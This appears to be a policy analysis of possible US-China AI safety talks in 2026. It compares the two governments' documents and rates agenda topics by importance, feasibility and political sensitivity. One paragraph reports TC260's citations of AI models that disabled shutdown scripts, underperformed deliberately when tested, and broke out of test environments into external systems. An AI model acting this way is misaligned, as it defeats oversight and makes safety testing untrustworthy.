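Both countries have issued major new texts since April 2024. The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025 and an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026. China's TC260 has released a new version of its safety framework every September, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write the latest version, which appeared on 14 September 2026.

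The table applies the study's three rules to these texts for three topics to illustrate how to update the grades. It uses far fewer documents than the study, and no second reader has checked the results.

| Topic | Study's finding, 2024 | US texts, 2025–26 | Chinese framework, 2026 | Illustrative grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI systems | Some Chinese concern, much more in the US; no separate grade | Research on control and interpretability | Detailed warnings about models that evade tests and shutdown | Moderate |
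| AI-enabled cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists | Some common ground; no separate grade | Government evaluation of advanced models for cyber risks | Warnings that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks | Strong |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate | Removal of diversity from NIST's guidance; opposition to "ideological bias" | Warnings about unfair or discriminatory results | Weak |

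The Chinese text has changed the most on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already noticed growing concern about it in the previous version. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control in one of its five governing principles. The committee cites reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they recognized a test. It also describes models that broke out of test environments and entered real external systems to improve their scores. The committee believes such behavior casts doubt on whether safety tests work at all.

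The Action Plan deals with the same technical problem more briefly. It calls for research on interpretability, control and robustness because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The White House presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake. TC260 lists threats to human survival among the risks that need prompt action. The two sides agree that control is an unsolved problem but give different reasons for caring about it, so the topic fits the rule for a moderate grade.

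In 2024, the American documents discussed loss of control at greater length than the Chinese ones, but an American delegation would now be wasting its time trying to persuade the Chinese that the danger is real. The two sides could go directly to the technical exchanges that Sheehan suggested at Brookings.

Officials in Beijing who don't write standards are also concerned about AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, recently called for China to set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks without delay, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). American officials can't tell from this whether Chen and TC260 worry about the same things, since a security minister may well be thinking of foreign spies as much as AI models that escape human control.

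The match on cyberattacks is closer. TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language. The Action Plan lists cyberattacks among the national security risks the government should evaluate advanced models for, in partnership with their developers. The June 2026 order added what MacCarthy and Schonander describe as a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. Under this framework, companies can voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

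Evidence from outside these policy texts supports a high grade. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that government AI institutes in the United States and Britain now consider AI-enabled cyber, biological and chemical terrorism a credible concern. In April 2026, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in London and signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical ability could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026). The scientists do not speak for their governments, but officials could use their statement as a shared technical starting point.

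The topic gets a strong grade only because it is worded narrowly. "AI and cybersecurity" in general would get a moderate grade at best. TC260 also worries that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance of cyber capabilities, and it lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the AI supply chain. The Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for checks on whether Chinese models contain backdoors. Even on misuse by non-state actors, Chinese scholars discuss differing perceptions of the risk, in a chapter of *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a March 2026 report from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

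By contrast, the two countries' documents now have less in common on bias. TC260 still uses the word for unfair results that come from poor training data or the preferences of a system's designers, which is close to what NIST and the Biden administration meant by it. The Action Plan instead calls for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. It also calls for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and for the government to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In 2024, a session on bias could have compared ways to detect discrimination in lending or hiring, but today it could easily become an argument about propaganda.

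These grades compare what institutions have published, and government practice can differ. The June 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, Lawfare reported, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. Someone who read only the order would think the American approach was voluntary and miss how much pressure the government was willing to apply.

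The Chinese framework has the opposite problem, because it may be stronger than its formal status suggests. It is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). China is also preparing binding rules. In July 2026 its standards authority approved work on a compulsory national standard for the security of AI agents, and its economic planning agency promised faster progress on an AI law, according to the Chinese industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Once the agent standard is published, it will show more clearly than the framework what Beijing is prepared to require from its own companies, and the grade for loss of control will need another review.

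## Rating topics by importance and feasibility

A list of specific topics with some common ground behind them will still be too long for one meeting. Planners can shorten it by rating each topic on importance and feasibility. Importance is the extent to which progress on the topic would reduce serious risk from AI. Feasibility is the chance that talks on the topic will lead to meaningful progress.

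Combining importance and feasibility into a single "priority" score hides the reason for a middling result. A topic may get 3 out of 5 because it is vital but nearly impossible to make progress on, or because it is easy but fairly minor. Scholars could work on the vital topic in Track II talks until governments are ready for it, while officials could take up the easy one next month, if only to get used to working together.

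Judgments of importance and feasibility are also hard to separate afterward. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The experts gave one estimate assuming that things carry on as before, and another assuming that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second. The experts may think this risk is fairly easy to reduce, or the estimate may have fallen that far because it started high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish these explanations, and they suggest a separate study of which remedies would work.

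A risk can also be severe without being an important topic for talks. The experts still gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance of reaching catastrophic levels after such efforts. But each government can address these problems alone, for example by retraining workers, so talks would probably reduce the danger very little.

### Whether the work needs the other government

Kimmel's first question for public comment is a good test to apply before rating a topic: would this safety effort do worse without the other country's government? A topic can deserve a 5 for importance and still fail this test. Protecting a model's trained parameters from theft matters a great deal, but an American company can do this for its own model without China's help.

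*What should be internationalised in AI governance?* gives four reasons for governments to work together on an AI issue: harm that crosses borders, companies that move to wherever the rules are weakest, gaps in some governments' ability to regulate, and systems that have to be compatible. Cross-border harm is a reason to discuss AI-designed pathogens, which could spread from one country to the other, and compatibility is a reason to discuss watermarks. Terrorists, like companies, can take advantage of weak rules, by using whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. Gaps in the ability to regulate are a weaker reason for US-China talks, since both governments have large bureaucracies and plenty of engineers to consult.

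The question is whether an effort would do worse if one country pursued it alone, which is a lower bar than whether it would fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, compares AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but cooperate on safety information and standards. Either company could build safe aircraft alone, but each can learn from the other's accidents. The same reasoning supports an exchange on methods for testing models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended starting with such an exchange, as part of a narrow conversation about kinds of misuse that neither government can contain alone.

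A topic that passes the test does not always need a negotiation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. American safety depended partly on Soviet weapons, but the United States already had the remedy and only had to explain it. If one country has a similar fix for an AI problem, a short briefing may be enough.

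The test works best as a yes-or-no question with a written reason. For each topic, planners should try to complete the sentence "The other government would contribute..." and drop the topic if they can't.

### Kimmel's poll of thirteen experts

Kimmel's poll, published in September 2026, appears to be the only public survey that rates specific topics for US-China AI talks by both importance and feasibility. Seven of the 13 respondents were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks about it. Each person rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for importance, which Kimmel called "value". Some topics came from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from news coverage of the dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in May.

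Kimmel defined the two scales almost as above, except that feasibility referred only to talks between governments. The Track II group and the former officials broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable, though the Track II group saw them as more urgent. The Track II group also rated nearly every topic as more feasible, while the former officials put only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility.

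| Topic | Former officials rated feasibility above 50% | Among the leaders on combined ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |
| CBRN threats that AI models could enable | No | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Risks specific to non-state actors | No | Yes |

Of the five topics, only nuclear risk scored well on both importance and feasibility. It was also the only one on which the two presidents had already made a statement, so the former officials' feasibility ratings may have reflected how easily governments could repeat what they had already said. Kimmel thought open-source software might benefit from a statement of principles but would require close cooperation.

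Kimmel recommends starting with CBRN threats, through a working group that first shares information that neither side loses much by sharing and later attempts more. Kimmel argues that officials can discuss CBRN threats, biosecurity controls and non-state actors in technical terms, and that the two governments' interests generally align on them. This is plausible and fits the overlap in the two countries' own documents. But the people with the most experience of official talks gave none of the three topics better than even odds. Kimmel does not explain how the two ratings or the two groups' responses were combined. The three topics may rank highest because everyone considers them important, or because the Track II group's optimism raised the result.

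These three topics also overlap heavily. Biological weapons are one kind of CBRN weapon, and terrorists are an obvious example of non-state actors who would want a model's help making them. A respondent who worries about that one scenario would rate all three topics highly, so the poll is better evidence for a single widely shared concern than for three separate agenda items. "Risks specific to non-state actors" also doesn't specify a risk, a type of system or an activity, so one respondent may have been thinking of ransomware gangs and another of nerve gas.

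The 50 percent figure is inexact because Kimmel gives no rule for turning a five-point rating into a percentage. A topic that averages 2.8 falls below 50 percent if 1 means no chance and 5 means certainty (45 percent), but above it if the score is divided by 5 (56 percent).

The averages are also unstable because the groups are small. If one of seven people changes a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average rises by almost 0.3. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the Track II group through contacts and referrals, so the respondents may share more opinions than a wider sample would.

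The poll's most serious gap is that it had no group of Chinese officials. Feasibility depends on both governments, and nobody in the poll was chosen for having worked inside the Chinese one. A Chinese view could change even the rating for nuclear risk. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. Sun proposes that the two sides instead go through the steps of deploying a nuclear weapon and deciding to use it, and look for specific risks at each step. On that view, talks about a ban deserve a low rating and talks about particular steps a higher one, but a single score for "nuclear risk" covers both.

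### Why the former officials were more pessimistic

Former officials have seen talks with China collapse over unrelated crises and both governments sign promises that came to little. Many American China specialists share their doubts. In *Surveying the Experts*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) asked 79 former US officials and China experts about the trade agreements that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in 2025. Just over half expected both governments to keep some commitments and fall short on others, and 34 percent expected neither to meet its commitments. The other 13 percent thought the United States would probably meet its commitments and China would not, and nobody expected the reverse.

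That survey had no question about AI. If Kimmel's former officials feel the same way, they would have marked down any topic that involves an agreement with Beijing. Their low scores would then reveal little about AI, but their ranking of the topics would still be informative.

The two groups may also have had different outcomes in mind, so both could be right about the same topic. A former negotiator may take "meaningful progress" to mean a commitment that the other government keeps, while a Track II participant may take it to mean that engineers from both countries agree on how to test a model.

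Selection probably affects the ratings too, because people who give their time to AI safety dialogues tend to believe that the dangers are serious and that dialogue helps. Saeri and colleagues mention that the experts who volunteered for their survey on AI risk may likewise be more worried than experts in general. But the Track II participants also have an advantage, because some of them had been discussing AI with Chinese experts. The former officials' experience must come mostly from other subjects, since the two governments had held only one dialogue devoted to AI by the summer of 2026.

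Planners should report the ratings of former officials and AI specialists separately, because averaging them would hide their differences. They should give more weight to the former officials on feasibility and to the AI specialists on importance. They should also define progress before anyone rates it, for example as "both governments confirm the same written text within a year", so that any remaining disagreement is about the topic.

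### Three ways to combine the scores

The way planners combine the ratings can change which topic comes first. The three topics below are invented, and so are their scores.

| Invented topic | Feasibility | Importance | Average | Product | Meets a minimum feasibility of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 10 | No |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 12 | Yes |
| Z | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 10.5 | Yes |

Averaging each topic's importance and feasibility ratings puts X and Y in a tie, with Z last. Multiplying the ratings instead ranks Y first, Z second and X last. Requiring a feasibility rating of at least 3 rules out X, even though it is by far the most important of the three.

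Averaging the two ratings lets an extra point of importance make up for a missing point of feasibility. This is reasonable if talks are useful even when they fail, for instance because officials learn how the other side thinks about a serious danger. Averaging is also good enough for a first sort of a long list, but it is a poor rule for the final choice because a topic with an importance of 5 and a feasibility of 1 would tie with a topic rated 3 on both.

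Multiplying importance by feasibility is closer to how people usually weigh an uncertain benefit, which is to multiply its size by the chance of getting it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used this rule to rank areas of technical AI research. They asked 53 experts to rate the areas they knew from a list of 105, then multiplied each area's average score for importance by its average for tractability, because they thought a priority should do well on both. Tests for CBRN capabilities came second, with 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability, or about 20 out of a possible 25, though only three experts rated them. The survey defined tractability as what $10 million could achieve in two years, so the score reflects how much progress researchers could make on such tests, not whether two rival governments could discuss them.

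The rule may undervalue the gravest risks because it treats a topic rated 5 for importance as less than twice as valuable as one rated 3. The real difference may be far larger. On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used, level 3 covers up to 99 casualties and level 5 begins at a million deaths.

The invented topics show how much this can matter. If a feasibility of 1 means no chance, 5 means certainty and the chance rises evenly between them, X has a 25 percent chance of success, Y 75 percent and Z 50 percent. If each extra point of importance also doubles the benefit, and success on a topic rated 3 is worth 1 unit, then success on X is worth 4 units. A 25 percent chance of 4 units gives X an expected benefit of 1. The expected benefit is 0.75 for Y and about 0.71 for Z, so X moves from last place to first. Planners should therefore ask the raters how much more an importance of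 5 is worth to them than a 3 before multiplying the ratings.

A minimum score is defensible when a failed discussion would do more harm than wasting time. This is true of official US-China meetings, which are rare and can end after one bad session. A minimum is harder to justify as an automatic rule, because one point from one rater can decide whether a topic passes. With seven raters and a minimum average of 3, for example, a topic passes if its scores add up to 21 and fails if they add up to 20.

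If topics in Kimmel's poll needed a rating of at least 50 percent from the former officials, only nuclear risk and open-source software would remain. This cutoff would exclude CBRN threats, the topic Kimmel recommends starting with.

A topic that misses the minimum should go to a different forum. O'Brien and colleagues separately listed eight research areas that experts considered very important but too hard for $10 million and two years, and suggested larger and longer programs for them. Track II talks can similarly take up important topics that are too hard for official meetings. For an official meeting, the safest rule is to set a minimum, look again at topics just below it, and multiply the scores of the rest, which leads to choosing Y. A Track II group that meets several times a year can tolerate some failures and might reasonably start with X.

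### Surveys with Chinese respondents

There is no known public survey in which Chinese officials or experts rate topics for US-China talks for both importance and feasibility. The nearest substitutes measure how worried people are or what kind of regulation they want.

Expert surveys reach few people in China. Of the participants in the study by Saeri and colleagues who gave a region, 79 percent were in North America or Europe and only 17 people were in Asia. More participants named weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern than any other risk, which supports the importance of misuse. But that category is much too broad for an agenda, because it covers both governments' autonomous weapons and lone criminals with ordinary AI tools. Competition between AI developers or states tied for the highest average severity, but none of the leading topics in Kimmel's poll deals with it directly.

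In surveys, the Chinese public ranks threats differently. For *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) asked 2,000 people in mainland China to rate 17 possible threats to their country from 1 to 5. Strategic competition with the United States came first at 3.60, and a technological blockade of China scored 3.28. The use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields scored 3.05, and uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI 2.86. Terrorism came last at 2.63.

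The survey asked about terrorism in general, while China's AI safety framework warns specifically that AI lets unskilled attackers do more, so the framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials will discuss. But if those officials share the respondents' views on terrorism, they would find an American agenda built around terrorists less urgent than American officials do. The survey is therefore a reason for American planners not to assume that Chinese officials will consider the topic as important as they do.

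One older survey asked a question close to whether each country needs the other. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. About 61 percent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, and about 26 percent thought it would be safe regardless. These students may become officials or engineers, but they were judging AI as a whole. Their greatest concern was the use of AI for surveillance, a topic Webster and Hass wanted to keep off the agenda.

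People can support cooperation in general without supporting every form of it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed about 2,000 people in each of seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. People in both China and the United States strongly supported regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. In each of the other five countries, respondents favored international rules. The survey did not mention talks between two governments, so it is weak evidence about them, but it suggests that an exchange of information would meet less public resistance than a common rule.

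The Tsinghua and Brookings dialogue could fill much of the gap by repeating Kimmel's poll with its own participants. Both delegations would rate the same specific items, in both languages, and each person would also predict the other delegation's ratings. If the Americans predicted that the Chinese would rate a topic 2 for feasibility and the Chinese rated it 4, the Americans would learn that they had been wrong to dismiss it.

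## Judging how politically sensitive a topic is

Political sensitivity is how much discussing a topic would hurt either government politically. Topics are often sensitive because they are tied to an existing dispute. Some topics that rate well for importance and feasibility would still embarrass the officials who agreed to discuss them.

Feasibility ratings already include part of this cost. Kimmel asked respondents to judge feasibility "given the numerous failure modes of U.S.-China dialogue", so a planner who marks a topic down again for being sensitive would count the same problem twice. It is more useful to find out what makes the topic costly, and for whom, because different wording can sometimes remove the problem. Four questions help:

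- Is the topic tied to a live dispute between the two governments?
- Would an agreement on it constrain one country more than the other?
- Could officials defend the discussion at home?
- Would it require one side to accept the other's description of its political system?

Each question needs one answer for Washington and another for Beijing.

A dispute is live if either government has recently acted on it, for example with a sanction, an export rule or a formal protest. Delegations often arrive with instructions to raise such disputes, and an agenda item on the same subject gives them a chance to do so.

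A neutrally worded rule can restrict one country more than the other. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open source. The leading American developers keep their best models closed, so a limit on releasing powerful open-weight models would restrict China more, even if it applied to both countries.

Planners can judge whether officials could defend a discussion by imagining them explaining it to their harshest domestic critic. When news of a possible AI dialogue broke in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that it would probably involve theft of intellectual property and that he would be "very wary of it". An American official therefore needs to be able to explain briefly what China will not learn from the session. A Chinese official has to satisfy critics who suspect that the United States uses safety to hold China back.

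The question about political systems is easy to overlook because one side may see its description of the other's system as plain fact. When the Americans complained in Geneva about China's misuse of AI, they probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights, according to Geopolitechs. PBS, reporting on the meeting, described China's digital surveillance system as one of the most intrusive in the world. A Chinese delegation can't discuss "misuse" in that sense without conceding that its own government misuses AI.

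The table gives illustrative answers for the main contested subjects, and for one uncontroversial subject as a comparison.

| Subject | Live dispute? | Which country would it constrain more? | Who would struggle to defend it at home? | Must a side accept the other's view of its political system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Yes | China | Both | No |
| Chinese open-weight models | Yes | China | Both | No |
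| Copying US models by training on their outputs | Yes | China | China | No |
| Chinese access to restricted US models | Yes | United States | United States | No |
| Censorship by AI models | Yes | China | Both | Yes |
| AI's effects on children and jobs | No | Neither | Neither | No |

The last row is based on Xiao, who thinks systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive area and the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. But each government can do most of the work on these risks without the other, so low sensitivity is a weak reason to use a rare meeting to discuss them.

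### Chip export controls

American rules on chip sales to China have recently become more selective. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for exporting certain chips, and during the Beijing summit in May, Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that the dispute continued because the conditions require a share of the revenue to go to the US government and the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese buyers worry about tampering and backdoors. By late May Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the arrangement.

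American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether chip controls came up in Beijing. On 14 May the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were "not a major topic of discussion" there. The next day Trump first said the issue had not come up, then said it had and that "something could happen on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC News it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and pull ahead. Meanwhile, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

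Fudan University calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI dialogues. An American planner who removes chips from the agenda to keep the talks technical may therefore look insincere to Beijing.

### Open-weight models and distillation

American worry about Chinese open-weight models is partly about safety. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Users can also modify a downloaded model without its developer knowing, which may remove even good safeguards.

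Chinese companies have a reason to keep releasing open models, since doing so spreads their technology through other countries' software. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict these models as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, warned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, civilian AI and scientific exchange as security threats. The topic would also be difficult for American officials, because their government's AI Action Plan praises open models for their "geostrategic value".

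Open models are a much less sensitive topic if the agenda item is how to make them safer. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend this approach because nobody in either country knows how to keep safeguards in place once users can alter a model. The two delegations could compare methods without discussing whether Chinese companies should stop publishing their models.

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, which can reproduce some of the original's abilities at much lower cost. Before the May summit, the White House issued a memorandum alleging "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, mainly by actors based in China. The dispute grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close enough to the best American models to shock Silicon Valley, according to Xiao. Bessent suggested possible sanctions against Chinese AI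 companies. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

Distillation is harder to put in neutral terms than open-weight models because the dispute is about the past conduct of particular companies. Delegations could in principle study whether a copied model refuses the same requests as the original, which matters for safety. But the Chinese side would probably expect the US to use the evidence in a sanctions case, and that fear would be reasonable while a Treasury secretary who has suggested sanctions leads the dialogue.

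### Access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Instead, it let selected organizations use Mythos to strengthen their own systems through a program called Project Glasswing. By July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the program covered 150 organizations in 15 countries but had included no Chinese institutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

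On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later it received the export control order that led it to withdraw its most advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 because the US government feared foreign adversaries and non-state actors would get around its safeguards. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

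MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst and partner at the consulting firm DGA Group, who calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" on the American side. An official who proposed access that spring or summer would have been offering Chinese institutions a tool that Washington was withholding from its allies. The official would also have had to justify offering it to a country that the White House accuses of copying American models and whose hackers, according to Asia Society, have targeted American infrastructure.

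The defensive case for access is still fairly strong. Chinese banks and factories run software with the same kinds of flaws as American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning by the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as the COVID pandemic did. Sharing the repairs would achieve part of the benefit without sharing the model. For example, if an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in open-source software that both countries use, it can publish the fix. Such repairs are one of the two topics that the former officials in Kimmel's poll rated as feasible.

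### Censorship and "values"

Censorship is the clearest case of a topic to leave out. The Chinese government requires AI companies to control political content, so an American complaint about censorship is a complaint about how the Communist Party governs. Kimmel believes the two governments will never agree on it, and recommends that Washington develop countermeasures at home and spread American AI products abroad. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, note that Chinese tests of AI models check for politically sensitive content. If Chinese officials proposed those tests as a shared safety standard, accepting them would require the Americans to treat criticism of a government as a hazard.

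Careless wording can cause the same problem in an ordinary technical item. According to Fudan University, Bessent has said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". After that, a Chinese official may read "best practices for model testing" as an invitation to adopt American values. Cai would accept an exchange of testing methods and incident reports if it were mutual, but not Chinese participation in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". An item in which each side presents one of its own tests would meet that condition.

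### The case for leaving disputes out

Several writers want to keep such disputes off the agenda. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded topics linked to existing tensions from their study. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a narrow technical agenda that also leaves out these topics, and they argue that the US should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do.

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, would exclude export controls for a different reason. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to gain technology it needs to catch up. He cites the Geneva meeting, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chips. The American delegation also complained, about Chinese misuse of AI, so the meeting only partly supports his view.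 It does show how quickly a grievance can take over a first meeting.

McGuire thinks Washington should tighten the controls while it talks. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He thinks closing the loopholes could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, and that China would have more reason to accept mutual constraints if it were far behind. Bessent made a related claim when he told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

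Chinese writers see this combination as evidence that American talk of AI safety serves to contain China. Kimmel describes a Chinese state media article claiming that the United States had conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Xiao makes the more measured complaint that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls against the Chinese developers it would have to work with. Fudan University describes the American debate as governed by a "binary logic" of staying dominant and stopping China from catching up.

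The charge has some basis in what Americans have written. Domino Theory summarizes a policy memo in which Anthropic argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their products out and spend less time making them safe. On this argument, the controls are a safety measure. The argument may be sincere, and even correct, but Chinese officials are unlikely to welcome it, because it implies that China would contribute to safety mainly by staying behind.

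McGuire and Xiao disagree about how pressure affects the other side. McGuire thinks it would eventually make Beijing willing to negotiate in good faith. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and Triolo argues that publicly describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. The events of 2026 fit either view. China agreed to a dialogue in May, soon after the White House memorandum on distillation, and attended the September talks after Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions. But Trump had also held back new export controls before the May summit, as a paper from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy notes (NCAFP 2026). Beijing may have agreed to talk because of the pressure, because of the restraint, or because it wanted the talks anyway. Xiao's advice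 is at least easy to follow for a few weeks before a meeting, since even a government that favors tighter controls can usually choose when to announce them.

### What exclusion can remove

Excluding every sensitive topic can leave little worth discussing. Bessent's original aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, but anyone, including a terrorist, can download an open-weight model. If the delegations can't discuss open-weight models, they can discuss only models whose developers already control access.

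Cyberattacks are another example. Asia Society considers them especially sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure, distillation and a long history of alleged theft. It thinks biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier starting points. Yet Mythos made cyberattacks the most urgent reason for talks, and Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon. If planners strictly applied a rule excluding anything "linked to existing tensions", they would have to leave out cyberattacks. But Siddiqui and colleagues also recommend that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and proliferation to non-state actors, which suggests they did not intend their rule to be so strict.

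Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, would go further and bargain over chip controls, the most sensitive subject. He supported the controls in January 2023, as he told The Wire China, but later concluded that they had failed to stop China from building powerful AI. He now thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact. If chips are what Beijing wants most, excluding them removes the strongest incentive the United States could offer. But such a bargain would make any safety agreement depend on a concession that Congress or the next president could reverse. NCAFP judged before the May summit that both governments would consider major concessions too politically damaging, and nothing the two sides have announced since suggests this has changed.

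Kimmel responds to the objection that a dispute can be important without belonging in a safety dialogue. The governments already discuss export controls in economic channels, and Kimmel would leave them there. This is a good answer for chips, because engineers can compare tests for biological risk without knowing how many H200s Alibaba may buy. It is weaker for open-weight models, because the political dispute and the safety risk are both about releasing the model weights.

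Planners should try to divide a sensitive subject into parts before excluding it. Parts that describe a shared danger can stay, and parts that involve blame or requests for concessions can go to another forum. For example, planners can keep "methods for keeping safeguards in open-weight models" but should move "limits on Chinese open-weight releases" elsewhere. They can drop censorship because no part of it describes a shared danger.

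### AI safety inside a trade negotiation

It was easier to send disputes to economic channels when safety talks took place elsewhere. In New York in September 2026, AI was on the agenda of the trade talks themselves. Greer, who took part alongside Bessent, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these controls as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the exchanges on AI as candid and constructive.

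If Greer meant the whole meeting, the United States had excluded chips from the channel that was supposed to handle them. Chinese officials would then have no forum for their complaint about chips, and would have good reason to raise it under any available AI item. Telling the other side to take a dispute elsewhere works only if a named body will hear it, preferably on a known date.

A trade setting also encourages bargaining. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to share its methods without asking for anything in return, but a trade negotiator's job is to exchange concessions. In September, negotiators also faced a deadline of 10 November, when both the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were due to expire. Under that pressure, a negotiator could easily demand a concession in return for cooperating on AI incidents. McGuire's fear that China will use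 safety talks to obtain technology is more plausible in trade talks than in a meeting of engineers.

Beijing and Washington may benefit from having the same people responsible for both AI and economic issues. He Lifeng can see that the Americans have not ignored China's economic complaints, and Bessent can stop a quarrel over tariffs from disrupting useful talks on AI. To gain this benefit, the two sides should discuss AI in a separate session, with its own agenda and public summary, and agree beforehand that neither will trade an AI item for a tariff concession.

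### When to reassess

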